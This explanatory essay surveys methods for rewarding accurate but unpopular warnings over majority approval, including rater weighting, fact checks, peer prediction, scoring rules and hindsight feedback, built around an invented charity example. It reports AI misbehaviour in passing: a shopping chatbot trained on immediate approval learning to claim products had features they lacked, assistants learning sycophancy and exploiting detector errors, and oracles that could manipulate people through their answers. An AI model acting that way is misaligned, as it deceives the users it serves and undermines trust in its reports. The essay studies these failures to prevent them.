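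AI programs may produce notes faster, and in 2026 they were already writing about 23% of the notes that reached Helpful status, according to a tracker run by Indicator. They could also introduce an optimizer, which the original system lacked. The covariance theorem implies that a program rewarded for getting its notes displayed would write more of whatever both camps already accept. It might learn to express difficult truths in ways that opponents can accept, or to avoid them.

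## Training signals that do not depend on the majority

Community Notes takes influence away from raters who often disagree with its final verdicts. This discourages anyone who spots a mistake nobody else has noticed, and the method fails completely once most raters are wrong. Researchers have proposed judging raters by how steady their errors are, by whether they get known facts right, or by how the group's answers compare with what people predicted. Another proposal corrects the reward that software learns from raters, without judging the raters themselves.

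### Grading raters by how steady their errors are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The first stage fits the usual Community Notes model, which predicts each rating from leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint. The second subtracts each prediction from the actual rating to get an error, then averages each rater's squared errors to get their error variance. It then refits the model, weighting each rater by one divided by their variance.

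A rater who typically misses the prediction by 0.2 has a variance of 0.04 and a weight of 25. One who typically misses by 0.5 has a variance of 0.25 and a weight of 4. If both rate the same note and their errors are independent, a simple average of the two ratings has an error variance of 0.073, compared with 0.034 for the weighted average.

This can help a dissenter whose disagreement follows a pattern. If a contributor always dislikes one camp's notes, the model learns to predict that, so its prediction errors stay small and the contributor keeps full influence.

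The researchers tested the method on Community Notes ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, predicting each week's ratings from earlier ones. Its mean error was 5.7% lower than the ordinary model's, and its median error was 28% lower. Typical predictions therefore improved much more than the worst ones. The test measured how well the method predicts ratings, and a method could predict raters' mistakes well without selecting more accurate notes for publication.

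The method also penalizes some well-informed dissenters. Suppose the bookkeeper rates 100 notes on the charity's forum. On 95 of them, her rating differs from the model's prediction by 0.2. On the five about the accounts, it differs by 0.8, because nobody else has read the accounts. Her variance rises from 0.04 to 0.07, and her weight falls from 25 to about 14. The model estimates a note's helpfulness from everyone's ratings, so her knowledge of one subject counts as error. A person who usually agrees with the group and disagrees once loses more influence than a partisan whose ratings are predictable.

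A rater who is consistently wrong keeps their influence. If a member marks every note as unhelpful without reading it, a low leniency estimate accounts for the general harshness, and the remaining errors reflect only how much the notes differ in helpfulness. If that spread has a standard deviation of 0.2, the member's variance is about 0.04, which gives them the same weight of 25 as a careful rater.

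Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, with enough ratings, no other weighting of this type estimates a note's helpfulness with less random error. But they assume in the proof that everyone reports their private opinion, and they suspect contributors had stopped doing so. They leave open whether the new rule would make contributors report honestly again. The rule would remove the direct reward for matching the verdict, but contributors could still gain weight by giving the rating the model predicts for someone with their views.

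### Checking raters against known facts

Ghasemi and Crowley do use outside information. Their method, Epistemic Source Alignment, relies on a small set of "axioms", facts or safety rules that the software can check without asking the raters. It works as follows:

1. All raters start with equal weight.
2. At random moments, about one step in ten in their experiments, the software compares every rater's rating with the known answer. The size of the gap is the rater's loss.
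3. It multiplies each rater's weight by exp(−η · loss), where η sets how quickly trust changes, and rescales the weights to add up to one.
4. It learns from the weighted average of the ratings.

The checks only determine which raters to trust. Raters still supply nearly all of the feedback, so checking a few facts can be enough.

In the earlier invented case, four loyal members and one honest rater judged whether to show the bookkeeper's warning. Suppose each check gives every loyal member a loss of 2 and the honest rater a loss of 0, and η is 0.5. Each check then multiplies each loyal member's weight relative to the honest rater's by exp(−1), or about 0.37.

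| Checks so far | Loyal members' combined weight, relative to the honest rater's | Weighted rating for showing the warning | Weighted rating for hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Two checks are enough to reverse the decision. In general, the biased raters' relative weight after t checks is at most its starting value times exp(−ηγt), where γ is the gap in average loss between the most accurate biased rater and the least accurate honest one.

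Ghasemi and Crowley tested the method in the three simulations where averaging had failed, each with 80% biased raters. In the grid world, the raters who overpraised the "candy" square also understated the danger of lava, reporting −1 when the true value was −50. At the rate the researchers chose, an error of 49 multiplies a rater's weight by about two in 100 billion, so one check removed nearly all of these raters' influence. The software then stopped seeking the candy square. In the task with ten options, the loss of true value slowed instead of growing steadily, even when the researchers added considerable noise to the checks. When every rater was biased, the method did no better than simple averaging.

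The simulated robot learned to hop about as well as one trained on the true reward. But the paper's list of settings gives the true reward as the signal for checking raters in that test, while an appendix describes a simpler check on whether the robot moved forward when it made an effort. If the list is right, the software could look up the correct answer one time in ten, far more often than a charity could.

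The lava check worked because the same raters were wrong about lava and candy. On the forum, loyal members might be right about everything easy to check, such as last year's membership or the date of the picnic, and wrong only about the treasurer. The gap γ would then be zero, and the loyal members would keep four times the honest rater's weight no matter how many checks the software made.

Raters may also adapt. Ghasemi and Crowley prove that a strategic rater who wants to keep their influence must keep their bias within twice the typical error in the checks. If the checks are off by 1 point on average, each loyal member could shift a rating by at most 2 points. If the loyal members all lowered one option by 2 and raised the other by 2, the group's average comparison would move by 3.2 points, less than the true 5-point advantage of showing the warning. However, the proof assumes that the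 checks are unbiased measures of whatever people are rating. A member who can guess which questions the software can check could answer those honestly and lie about the rest.

Someone also has to choose the facts. If the treasurer supplies them, and one is a signed statement that the accounts balance, the bookkeeper would fail each check. After ten checks, her weight would be about 0.00001 of the loyal members' combined weight. Ghasemi and Crowley consider the reliance on fixed, hand-written axioms their method's main limitation and hope to automate the choice of axioms. The charity would still have to decide which records to trust. Statements sent directly by the bank would be a better source than the treasurer's summary. An outside auditor would be better still, but would cost money.

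### Comparing answers with predicted answers

People who know an unpopular truth often also know that it is unpopular. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to use this. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one more common than people predicted, even if most people chose something else.

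Suppose the charity asks all 1,000 members whether the accounts are short, and 30% say yes. On average, those members predict that 20% of the membership will say yes, while the other 70% predict 10%. The average prediction across all members is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%. The actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted, so "yes" wins even though most members said no.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate the logic by asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a question many Americans get wrong. The capital is Harrisburg. Imagine that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People who know both figures, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote of 60% is lower than they predicted, which shows that the answer is no. Weighting votes by confidence would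 not have helped, because people on both sides were about equally sure.

*Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that, in theory, the rule recovers the right answer with certainty as the crowd grows without limit, even if the average member does worse than chance. Prelec and colleagues caution that in practice, the answer that best fits people's evidence may be wrong if that evidence is incomplete or misleading.

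The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting on 490 yes-or-no judgements about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted a split close to 50:50, so their predictions added little information to the votes.

The art questions resemble the bookkeeper's problem because most people reasonably assume that an unfamiliar painting is not expensive. An art professional shown a $100,000 painting had a 30% chance of placing it in the right half of the price range, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The majority did worse because the panelists shared the same background assumption, and combining their votes counted it repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to judge a painting expensive from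 50% to about 25%. Most charity treasurers are honest, so a majority vote on any particular treasurer is similarly biased toward judging them honest.

The rule has done less well at predicting the future. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three preregistered studies. The table shows how often each method was right.

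| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Football games, all participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football games, best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, all participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| US elections, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball games, mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

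The rule helped slightly when participants knew the subject well, but the gain for the best-informed football fans was only 2.5 games out of 216. Compared with majority voting, it did worst among self-described experts. So the charity would do better to ask members with bookkeeping experience than those who feel sure about the accounts.

#### Lone warners and false predictions

The rule works only if several people have noticed the problem. If the bookkeeper is the only one of 1,000 members who has read the accounts, just 0.1% will say the accounts are short. Her answer would win only if members predicted, on average, that even fewer would give it. That is unlikely, so she would first have to show the accounts to others.

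Members can also lie about their predictions. Suppose 50 members believe the false story about the treasurer's boat and expect 20% of the membership to agree, while the other 950 expect 4.5%. The average prediction is 5.3%, just above the actual 5%, so the rule rejects the story. If the 50 instead claim to expect no agreement at all, the average falls to 4.3%, and the rule accepts it. Loyal members could also defeat the bookkeeper's true warning by inflating their predictions. If 189 of them predicted that everyone would call the accounts short, the average prediction would rise from 13% to just over 30%, and the rule would reject her warning.

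*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule assumes nobody votes strategically, and proposes a different mechanism to encourage truthful voting. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people through an older scoring method, the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) designed in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* for questions where nobody can check the truth. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so the 189 loyal members would lose points. The other part is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's actual share to its predicted share. With simple averages of the predictions, "short" would earn ln(0.30/0.13) = 0.84 and "fine" would earn ln(0.70/0.87) = −0.22.

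Under the assumptions of the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method, honesty gives the best expected score even to people who expect to be in the minority, which is an advantage over consensus-based auditing. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports experiments that asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognized, when a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalized claims to recognize the fake items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

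Those participants had little reason to lie except to seem knowledgeable. A member who wants to protect the treasurer may not care about points. The truth serum also rewards people for stating what they believe, and most loyal members believe the accounts are fine.

#### Training language models in the same way

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) turned a related method, peer prediction, into a reward for language models that doesn't require anyone to know the correct answer. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without help and then after reading another model's answer. The reward for the answer the expert read is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first. For example, the reward is 0.69 if the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4, and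 −0.69 if it falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

The idea is that well-informed answers help predict even badly informed ones. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. The bookkeeper, for example, could explain that most members will call the accounts fine because the summary page adds up.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores then restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters, but this method worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

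But the method still depends partly on the majority. Only one of the four models that supplied the answers had instructions to deceive. In separate tests where two or three of the four were deceptive, an expert with 7 billion parameters scored the deceptive answers higher. A much smaller expert still scored the honest answers higher when two were deceptive, but its results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues describe collusion as an unsolved problem.

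The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction might therefore reward people more reliably for adding up the charity's accounts correctly than for judging correctly whether to trust the person who prepared them.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues accept that people's preferences may favour agreement, and change the reward before it reaches the assistant. They require that training must not make the assistant agree with a user's false belief more often than the starting version did. Many trained assistants would satisfy that condition. The researchers prove that exactly one of them stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced, and that developers can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer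 that agrees with a false belief:

λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀)/β)

Here β is the optimization pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of exp(βr) for agreeing and correcting answers, as in the covariance theorem. If agreement has no advantage, the penalty is zero and training continues as usual.

The same formula can protect warnings on the forum by adding a bonus for warnings instead of penalizing all other posts. In the earlier example, warnings had a reward of 0.2 and other posts had 0.6. A bonus of 0.4 makes the rewards equal, so warnings return to their original 10% of what members see, however strong the optimization.

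If 40% of the warnings are true, though, this bonus also restores all the false alarms. The next table shows what members would see at β = 5 if the software gave the 0.4 bonus to different sets of warnings. The imperfect detector in the last row misjudges one in five true warnings and one in five false ones.

| Warnings that get the bonus | True warnings, as a share of all posts seen | False warnings, as a share of all posts seen |
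|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| All | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Only true ones | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| Those that an imperfect detector marks as true | 3.5% | 1.9% |

Even the imperfect detector would be useful, because nearly two-thirds of the warnings members saw would be true. But building it requires solving the charity's original problem of how software can tell whether the bookkeeper is right.

The original version by Shapira and colleagues requires detecting both that the user's belief is false and that the answer agrees with it. To detect agreement, they suggest using a language model as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a tool that reads the assistant's internal activity. All of these make mistakes, which the assistant may learn to exploit. For example, it could tell a worried member that "many people have confidence in the treasurer", which is true and reassuring but might not count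 as agreement.

Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all questions. This prevents agreement with false beliefs from rising on average, but the assistant could still agree more with loyal members' false beliefs if it agreed less with those of others.

A bonus based on averages can also miss ordinary warnings. In the earlier variation where a few very welcome warnings crowded out the rest, warnings as a whole became more common. The formula would therefore set the bonus to zero and do nothing to help the ordinary ones.

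The correction also preserves the starting model's behavior. Yang and colleagues' small models acquired most of their sycophancy before preference training, so this method would not remove that part.

Shapira and colleagues describe their analysis of the correction as theoretical. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their smaller correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty would.

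### What each signal needs and what it costs to game

| Signal | What the charity must know | A cheap way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady errors | Only the ratings | Rate by habit, or as people with similar views usually do |
| Known facts | Facts that biased raters will get wrong | Answer honestly only where a check is possible, or influence the choice of facts |
| Surprisingly popular answers | Members' answers and their predictions of one another's answers | Lie about the prediction |
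| Corrected reward | Which warnings are true, or which answers agree with a false belief | Use wording that the detector misjudges |

The signals that need the least knowledge are the easiest to game. A member who marks everything as unhelpful can act alone and, in the example above, counts for as much as six honest but erratic raters. Lying about predictions took 50 members in one example and 189 in the other, which would require some organization but no special skill. To defeat a check against bank records, a member would have to work out which questions the records can answer, or persuade someone to change the records.

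The charity could combine the methods by using surprisingly popular answers only to choose which claims an auditor examines. The 50 members who believe in the boat could then cause a needless audit, but their answers would not decide whether the treasurer is guilty. The 189 loyal members could still keep the bookkeeper's warning off the auditor's list, so the auditor should also pick some claims at random. Each finding would give the software a known fact about the subject on which loyal members are biased, and an example for training a detector of true warnings.

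## Training signals that grade a warning by what happens

An auditor can find out whether money is missing today, but many warnings are about the future. Suppose the bookkeeper also predicts that the charity will run short of cash and miss its payroll next year. Nobody can verify that yet, but the forum's software could record her forecast and grade it a year later by the outcome. Other members' opinion of her would then not affect the grade.

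### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the term (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. The other term, p(1 − p), reflects how unpredictable the event is. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

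Suppose the bookkeeper gives a shortfall a 30% chance and the rest of the group gives it 2%. If 30% is right, her expected score is 0.21 and the group's is 0.29, where lower is better. She scores better even though 70% of such warnings do not come true. A system that counted only right and wrong calls would favour the group, which dismisses every warning and is right 70% of the time.

Her advantage shows only over many forecasts. She scores worse than the group in the 70% of cases without a shortfall (0.09 against almost zero) and better in the other 30% (0.49 against 0.96). She would need about 43 independent forecasts like this one for her expected lead to reach twice its standard error, and most warners never make that many.

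### When members act on the warning

Now suppose the members believe her, order an audit and freeze large payments, which cuts the risk to 3%.

| Members' response | Risk of a shortfall | Expected score for a 30% forecast | Expected score for a 2% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the warning | 30% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Act on the warning | 3% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The accurate warner now looks worse than the people who saw no danger. The two forecasts score equally well when the remaining risk is 16%, so the audit only has to cut the risk roughly in half for the group to score better.

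In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) expresses this by making the probability of an outcome depend on both the case and the prediction. For the charity, that probability is 30% after a forecast of 2%, and 3% after a forecast of 30%.

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate. If members act only on forecasts of 10% or more, the risk is 3% after those forecasts and 30% after lower ones. The bookkeeper would get her best expected score, 0.034, by forecasting exactly 10%, even though she would then believe the risk is 3%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when forecasts can change outcomes, the forecasts with the best expected score generally differ from the forecaster's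 beliefs.

That distortion is harmless here because members still act, but other distortions can do harm. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events. If someone announces a 97% chance that a charity will collapse and donors leave in response, the true chance may become 97%. The expected score is then 0.03, as good as for an accurate forecast about a safe charity.

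In hospitals, successful warnings can already look like mistakes. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe software that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone and blood pressure holds, the prediction counts as an error. The models that prompt the most successful treatment may therefore look the least accurate, and doctors may stop trusting them. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a simulation using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which acting on predictions made them less accurate over time.

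People can make the same mistake without a scoring rule. The health-policy article *COVID-19* notes that people often undervalue or resent prevention because its benefits are hidden, and that public health officials sometimes became scapegoats during the pandemic. It calls this an example of the prevention paradox. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose originally used that idea for a related problem. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* explains that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each participant. Both problems could hurt the bookkeeper, because every member helps pay for the audit and then sees nothing happen.

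### Scoring a claim about the present

The simplest remedy is to score a claim that was already true or false when the bookkeeper made it, such as "the accounts were at least $60,000 short on March 31". If she gives this a 90% chance, the group gives it 10% and an auditor finds the gap, she scores 0.01 and the group scores 0.81. Those scores stay the same even if the members then rescue the charity. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists using outcomes fixed before a decision as a known way to score advice that people follow. The date in the claim matters because the treasurer could read the post and return the money before the auditor arrives.

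Like the checks against verified facts in the previous section, this signal needs an auditor whom the treasurer doesn't control. The auditor must also investigate warnings that members don't believe, or unpopular warners will never get a score. The signal can't grade warnings about harm that hasn't begun, such as the danger of lending the charity's reserves to a risky business.

### Forecasting what would happen without action

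The bookkeeper could instead give two forecasts, 30% if nobody acts and 3% if the members order an audit. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that such forecasts can be correct whatever people decide, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through their decision. In the paper's Covid-19 example, a forecast of many infections may prompt social distancing and so prove wrong, but a forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it can still be right.

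The software would score only the forecast that matched what members did. If they ordered the audit, it would grade the bookkeeper on her 3% forecast, for an expected score of 0.029. She would no longer lose points when members heeded her warning, but she would gain no credit either, because a group that forecast 2% with or without an audit would also score 0.029. Their main disagreement was about what would happen without an audit, and nobody would have tested that.

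Advisers can also improve their scores by lying about an option so that it is never tried. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the decision maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest adviser gets the better option chosen and has an expected Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. An adviser who falsely gives the better option a 20% chance gets the worse option chosen and scores 0.19, because its outcome is easier to predict. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries the better option.

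*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making two or more forecasters compete, so that one's gain in accuracy is another's loss. Because an easier question helps both sides, neither gains by steering the decision towards it. The paper proves that this zero-sum competition can produce honest forecasts for every option, and the method worked in a toy experiment. On the forum, it would require a second forecaster who also understood the accounts.

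Another method, which Boeken and colleagues call a utility score, rewards forecasters according to how well the decision turns out. Suppose a forecaster gets 1 point if the charity meets its payroll and 0 if it doesn't, and loses 0.03 points if there is an audit. The bookkeeper expects 0.94 points if her warning leads to an audit, and 0.70 if she says nothing. At a second charity, the risk of missing payroll is only 2%, and an audit would cut it to 1%. A member who knows this expects 0.96 points for raising a false alarm and 0.98 for staying quiet, so she, like the bookkeeper, does best by being honest.

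This could work well as a reward for training an AI adviser. But it is a poor guide to which member to trust, because the false alarm at the safe charity would earn slightly more points than the bookkeeper's true warning.

### Hiding some warnings at random

To test the 30% forecast directly, someone has to leave the danger alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, build this into a hypothetical AI system that only answers questions, which they call a counterfactual oracle. They wanted to prevent a very capable system from manipulating people through its answers. Most of the time, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. Occasionally, chosen at random, the software hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and then scores the forecast:

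reward = I × S(outcome, forecast)

I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it, and S is a proper scoring rule where higher scores are better. Since only hidden answers can earn a reward, the system does best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. For the bookkeeper's warning, that forecast is 30%, which is the number members need to decide whether to act.

In a small experiment, a neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, and each public prediction changed the company's profit. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden but not when they were public, because it kept predicting the profits the companies would have made without them. If a warning of a 30% risk lowered that risk to 3%, there would be the same kind of gap between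 prediction and outcome, but the warning would not have been a mistake.

On the forum, this method would mean hiding accurate warnings on purpose. It took about 43 cases to distinguish the bookkeeper's forecasts from the group's. If the software hid 43 such warnings, about 13 shortfalls would follow, compared with about one if members had acted on all of them. Staff at roughly 12 charities would miss their pay, without having agreed to it, so that the software could learn whose forecasts were reliable. The test would also fail if another member posted the same warning. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a similar reason for not putting a hidden question to a second oracle.

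Hospitals face a milder version of this choice when they randomly assign some wards or teams to work without a prediction model. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials but acknowledge they can be expensive, slow or unethical. The charity could limit the harm by hiding only warnings about small losses, though someone who judges small losses well may not judge large ones well.

It could also score the warnings that members ignored anyway, but members probably ignore weaker warnings more often, so these would not be a fair sample. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes another design, which hides answers only inside the AI system's own planning model. That hurts nobody, but the forecasts are then only as good as the model's predictions of what happens when people ignore a warning.

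### Training models on real outcomes

Developers have started to train language models on real events instead of people's approval. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about the news, such as whether a candidate would win an election. The model saw only information from before a cutoff date, gave a probability, and received a reward based on the outcome, which came 7 to 90 days after the forecast.

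On 965 new questions, training on the Brier score improved the model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. Always forecasting 28.5%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.204. The researchers left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model because it would have reduced accuracy to keep the two models similar.

They also compared five proper scoring rules, which all reward honesty in theory but produced somewhat different forecasters. The model trained on the Brier score was best at telling likely events from unlikely ones, while the probabilities from the model trained on the logarithmic score best matched how often events happened. Most of the five comparisons used a single training run, so chance may explain some of the differences.

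The logarithmic score penalizes people especially heavily for confidently dismissing a real danger. A forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If a shortfall is 30% likely and members ignore the warning, the bookkeeper's expected penalty is 0.61 and the group's is 1.19, a much wider relative gap than the one between their Brier scores of 0.21 and 0.29.

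In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on a daily cycle. Each evening the models searched the web and made forecasts about the next day. The following evening, software looked up the results and calculated rewards using the Brier score. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days. But the researchers discarded about 36% of questions because they had no retrievable answer at the scheduled check.

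Neither reward depends on whether anyone liked the forecast, which makes both attractive for protecting dissenters. But the typical fraud in the ACFE study went undetected for a year. Software that discarded unresolved questions would throw out most warnings about such frauds, and software that counted "not found within 90 days" as "no fraud" would mark accurate warnings wrong.

The training also doesn't account for warnings that people act on. *Future-as-Label* (2026), whose procedure Turtel and colleagues follow, is designed for outcomes that are independent of the model. That is reasonable for an election forecast that no voter reads. But if members act on a model's warnings, training it on the results would teach it that the dangers it warned about were small.

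### Feedback given in hindsight

Another approach still asks people for their approval, but only after they have seen the consequences. The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update came from users who often could not yet know how the advice would turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the alternative mainly with a shopping chatbot that could see the features of three products. The shopper could not see them and had to ask. Training worked as follows:

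1. A language model playing the shopper talks to the chatbot and chooses a product, or none.
2. A "world model", also a language model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television really has the 8K resolution the shopper wanted.
3. The simulated shopper compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
4. The chatbot learns to produce conversations like the preferred one.

When the simulated shoppers judged the chatbot before seeing any outcome, their satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to them fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Satisfaction and benefit both rose when the shoppers instead judged the chatbot after seeing the outcome.

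The researchers then tested trained chatbots with 200 people. They scored true benefit as −1 for a product that didn't meet the person's needs, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
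| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that surveyed customers only at the end of the conversation would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots.

The people in this test saw real product information, but the training outcomes were simulated. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfect, and can even come from the chatbot's own world model, because what the chatbot tells the shopper cannot change the simulated result. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by raising false hopes. But a simulation can contain the same mistake as the group. A world model built on the assumption that treasurers are honest would simulate a healthy charity, and raters would mark down the bookkeeper's warning. The shopping test avoided this problem by using a table of each product's true features, which the charity doesn't have.

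Hindsight feedback also gives little credit for harm avoided. In the human study, buyers learned whether their purchase met their needs, but people who bought nothing got no new information. A shopper whom the chatbot had correctly talked out of a bad purchase would therefore never find out that the advice was right.

### False alarms

Any system that protects warnings will also let through some false alarms. Suppose a company runs forums for many charities and collects 1,000 dissenting posts, of which 20 are right. If its software lets through 80% of the right posts and 5% of the rest, that makes 16 true warnings and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of the posts it lets through are right.

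Whether that is good enough depends on what the charities do next. They should act when

probability × loss > cost of acting

Loss here means the loss that acting would prevent. Suppose an audit costs $2,000 and would prevent a $69,000 loss if the warning is right. The audit is worthwhile if the warning has more than a 2.9% chance of being right. An unchecked post has a 2% chance, just below that threshold, while a post that the software passes has a 25% chance. The next table compares three policies for all 1,000 posts.

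| Policy | Cost of audits | Losses not prevented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit nothing | $0 | $1,380,000 | $1,380,000 |
| Audit after every post | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Audit after the 65 posts that pass | $130,000 | $276,000 | $406,000 |

A check that is wrong about three-quarters of the posts it passes still saves a great deal of money. But a 25% chance that a post is right does not justify every response. If suspending a treasurer did $30,000 of harm whether or not they were guilty, and prevented the full loss if they were, the charity should wait until the probability of guilt exceeded 43%.

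*Proper Calibeating* (2026) restates the known result that every proper scoring rule is equivalent to the loss someone suffers by making the best decision for a given forecast. The charity could therefore grade forecasts in dollars. If there is a 30% chance that money is missing, the bookkeeper's forecast leads to an audit, which costs $2,000, while the group's forecast of 2% leads to no audit and an expected loss of $20,700. This score would treat forecasts of 3% and 90% alike, because both lead to an audit, so it measures useful advice better than precise beliefs.

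A stricter alarm threshold in a hospital warning system reduces false alarms but misses more deaths. The model in *Dynamic Prediction of Day Mortality in Patients With Trauma* identified 56 of 67 deaths with 128 false alarms at one threshold, and 31 deaths with ten false alarms at a stricter one. Too many false alarms can make people ignore the true ones. A study quoted in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* found that nurses ignored most of one system's alerts.

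The charity's check could also be much worse than the invented one. *From Algorithm to Bedside* describes a sepsis model used in hundreds of US hospitals. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays.

### Keeping the post visible and protecting its author

The rule for acting applies to messages, not their senders, so it could put the bookkeeper's post on an auditor's list even if she had joined the forum the day before. It would not stop members from shunning her, or the software from lowering her reputation score when they rated her badly. Hindsight feedback can teach an assistant to pass on unwelcome facts, but it also does not protect the member who discovered them.

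A good record of Brier scores could give the bookkeeper's later forecasts more weight, but it comes too late to help her first warning reach anyone. Hiding warnings at random makes this worse, because it improves her record only by keeping some of her posts from readers.

A badly designed record can also penalize accurate members. Suppose the software suspends members after three warnings in a row fail to come true. An honest member whose warnings each have a 30% chance of coming true would have a 34% chance of suspension after her first three warnings. If the group acted on all three and cut each risk to 3%, her chance of suspension would rise to 91%.

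Scoring checkable claims avoids this and still holds false accusers responsible. A member who gave the story about the treasurer's boat a 95% chance would receive a penalty of 0.90 once an auditor disproved it, while one who gave it 10% would receive 0.01. The software could leave everyone's standing unchanged until the auditor reported.

The software could also show a warning without its author's name, so that members who dislike bad news would have nobody to blame. The bookkeeper would get no public credit, but the software could still add the result to her private record and give her next forecast more weight.
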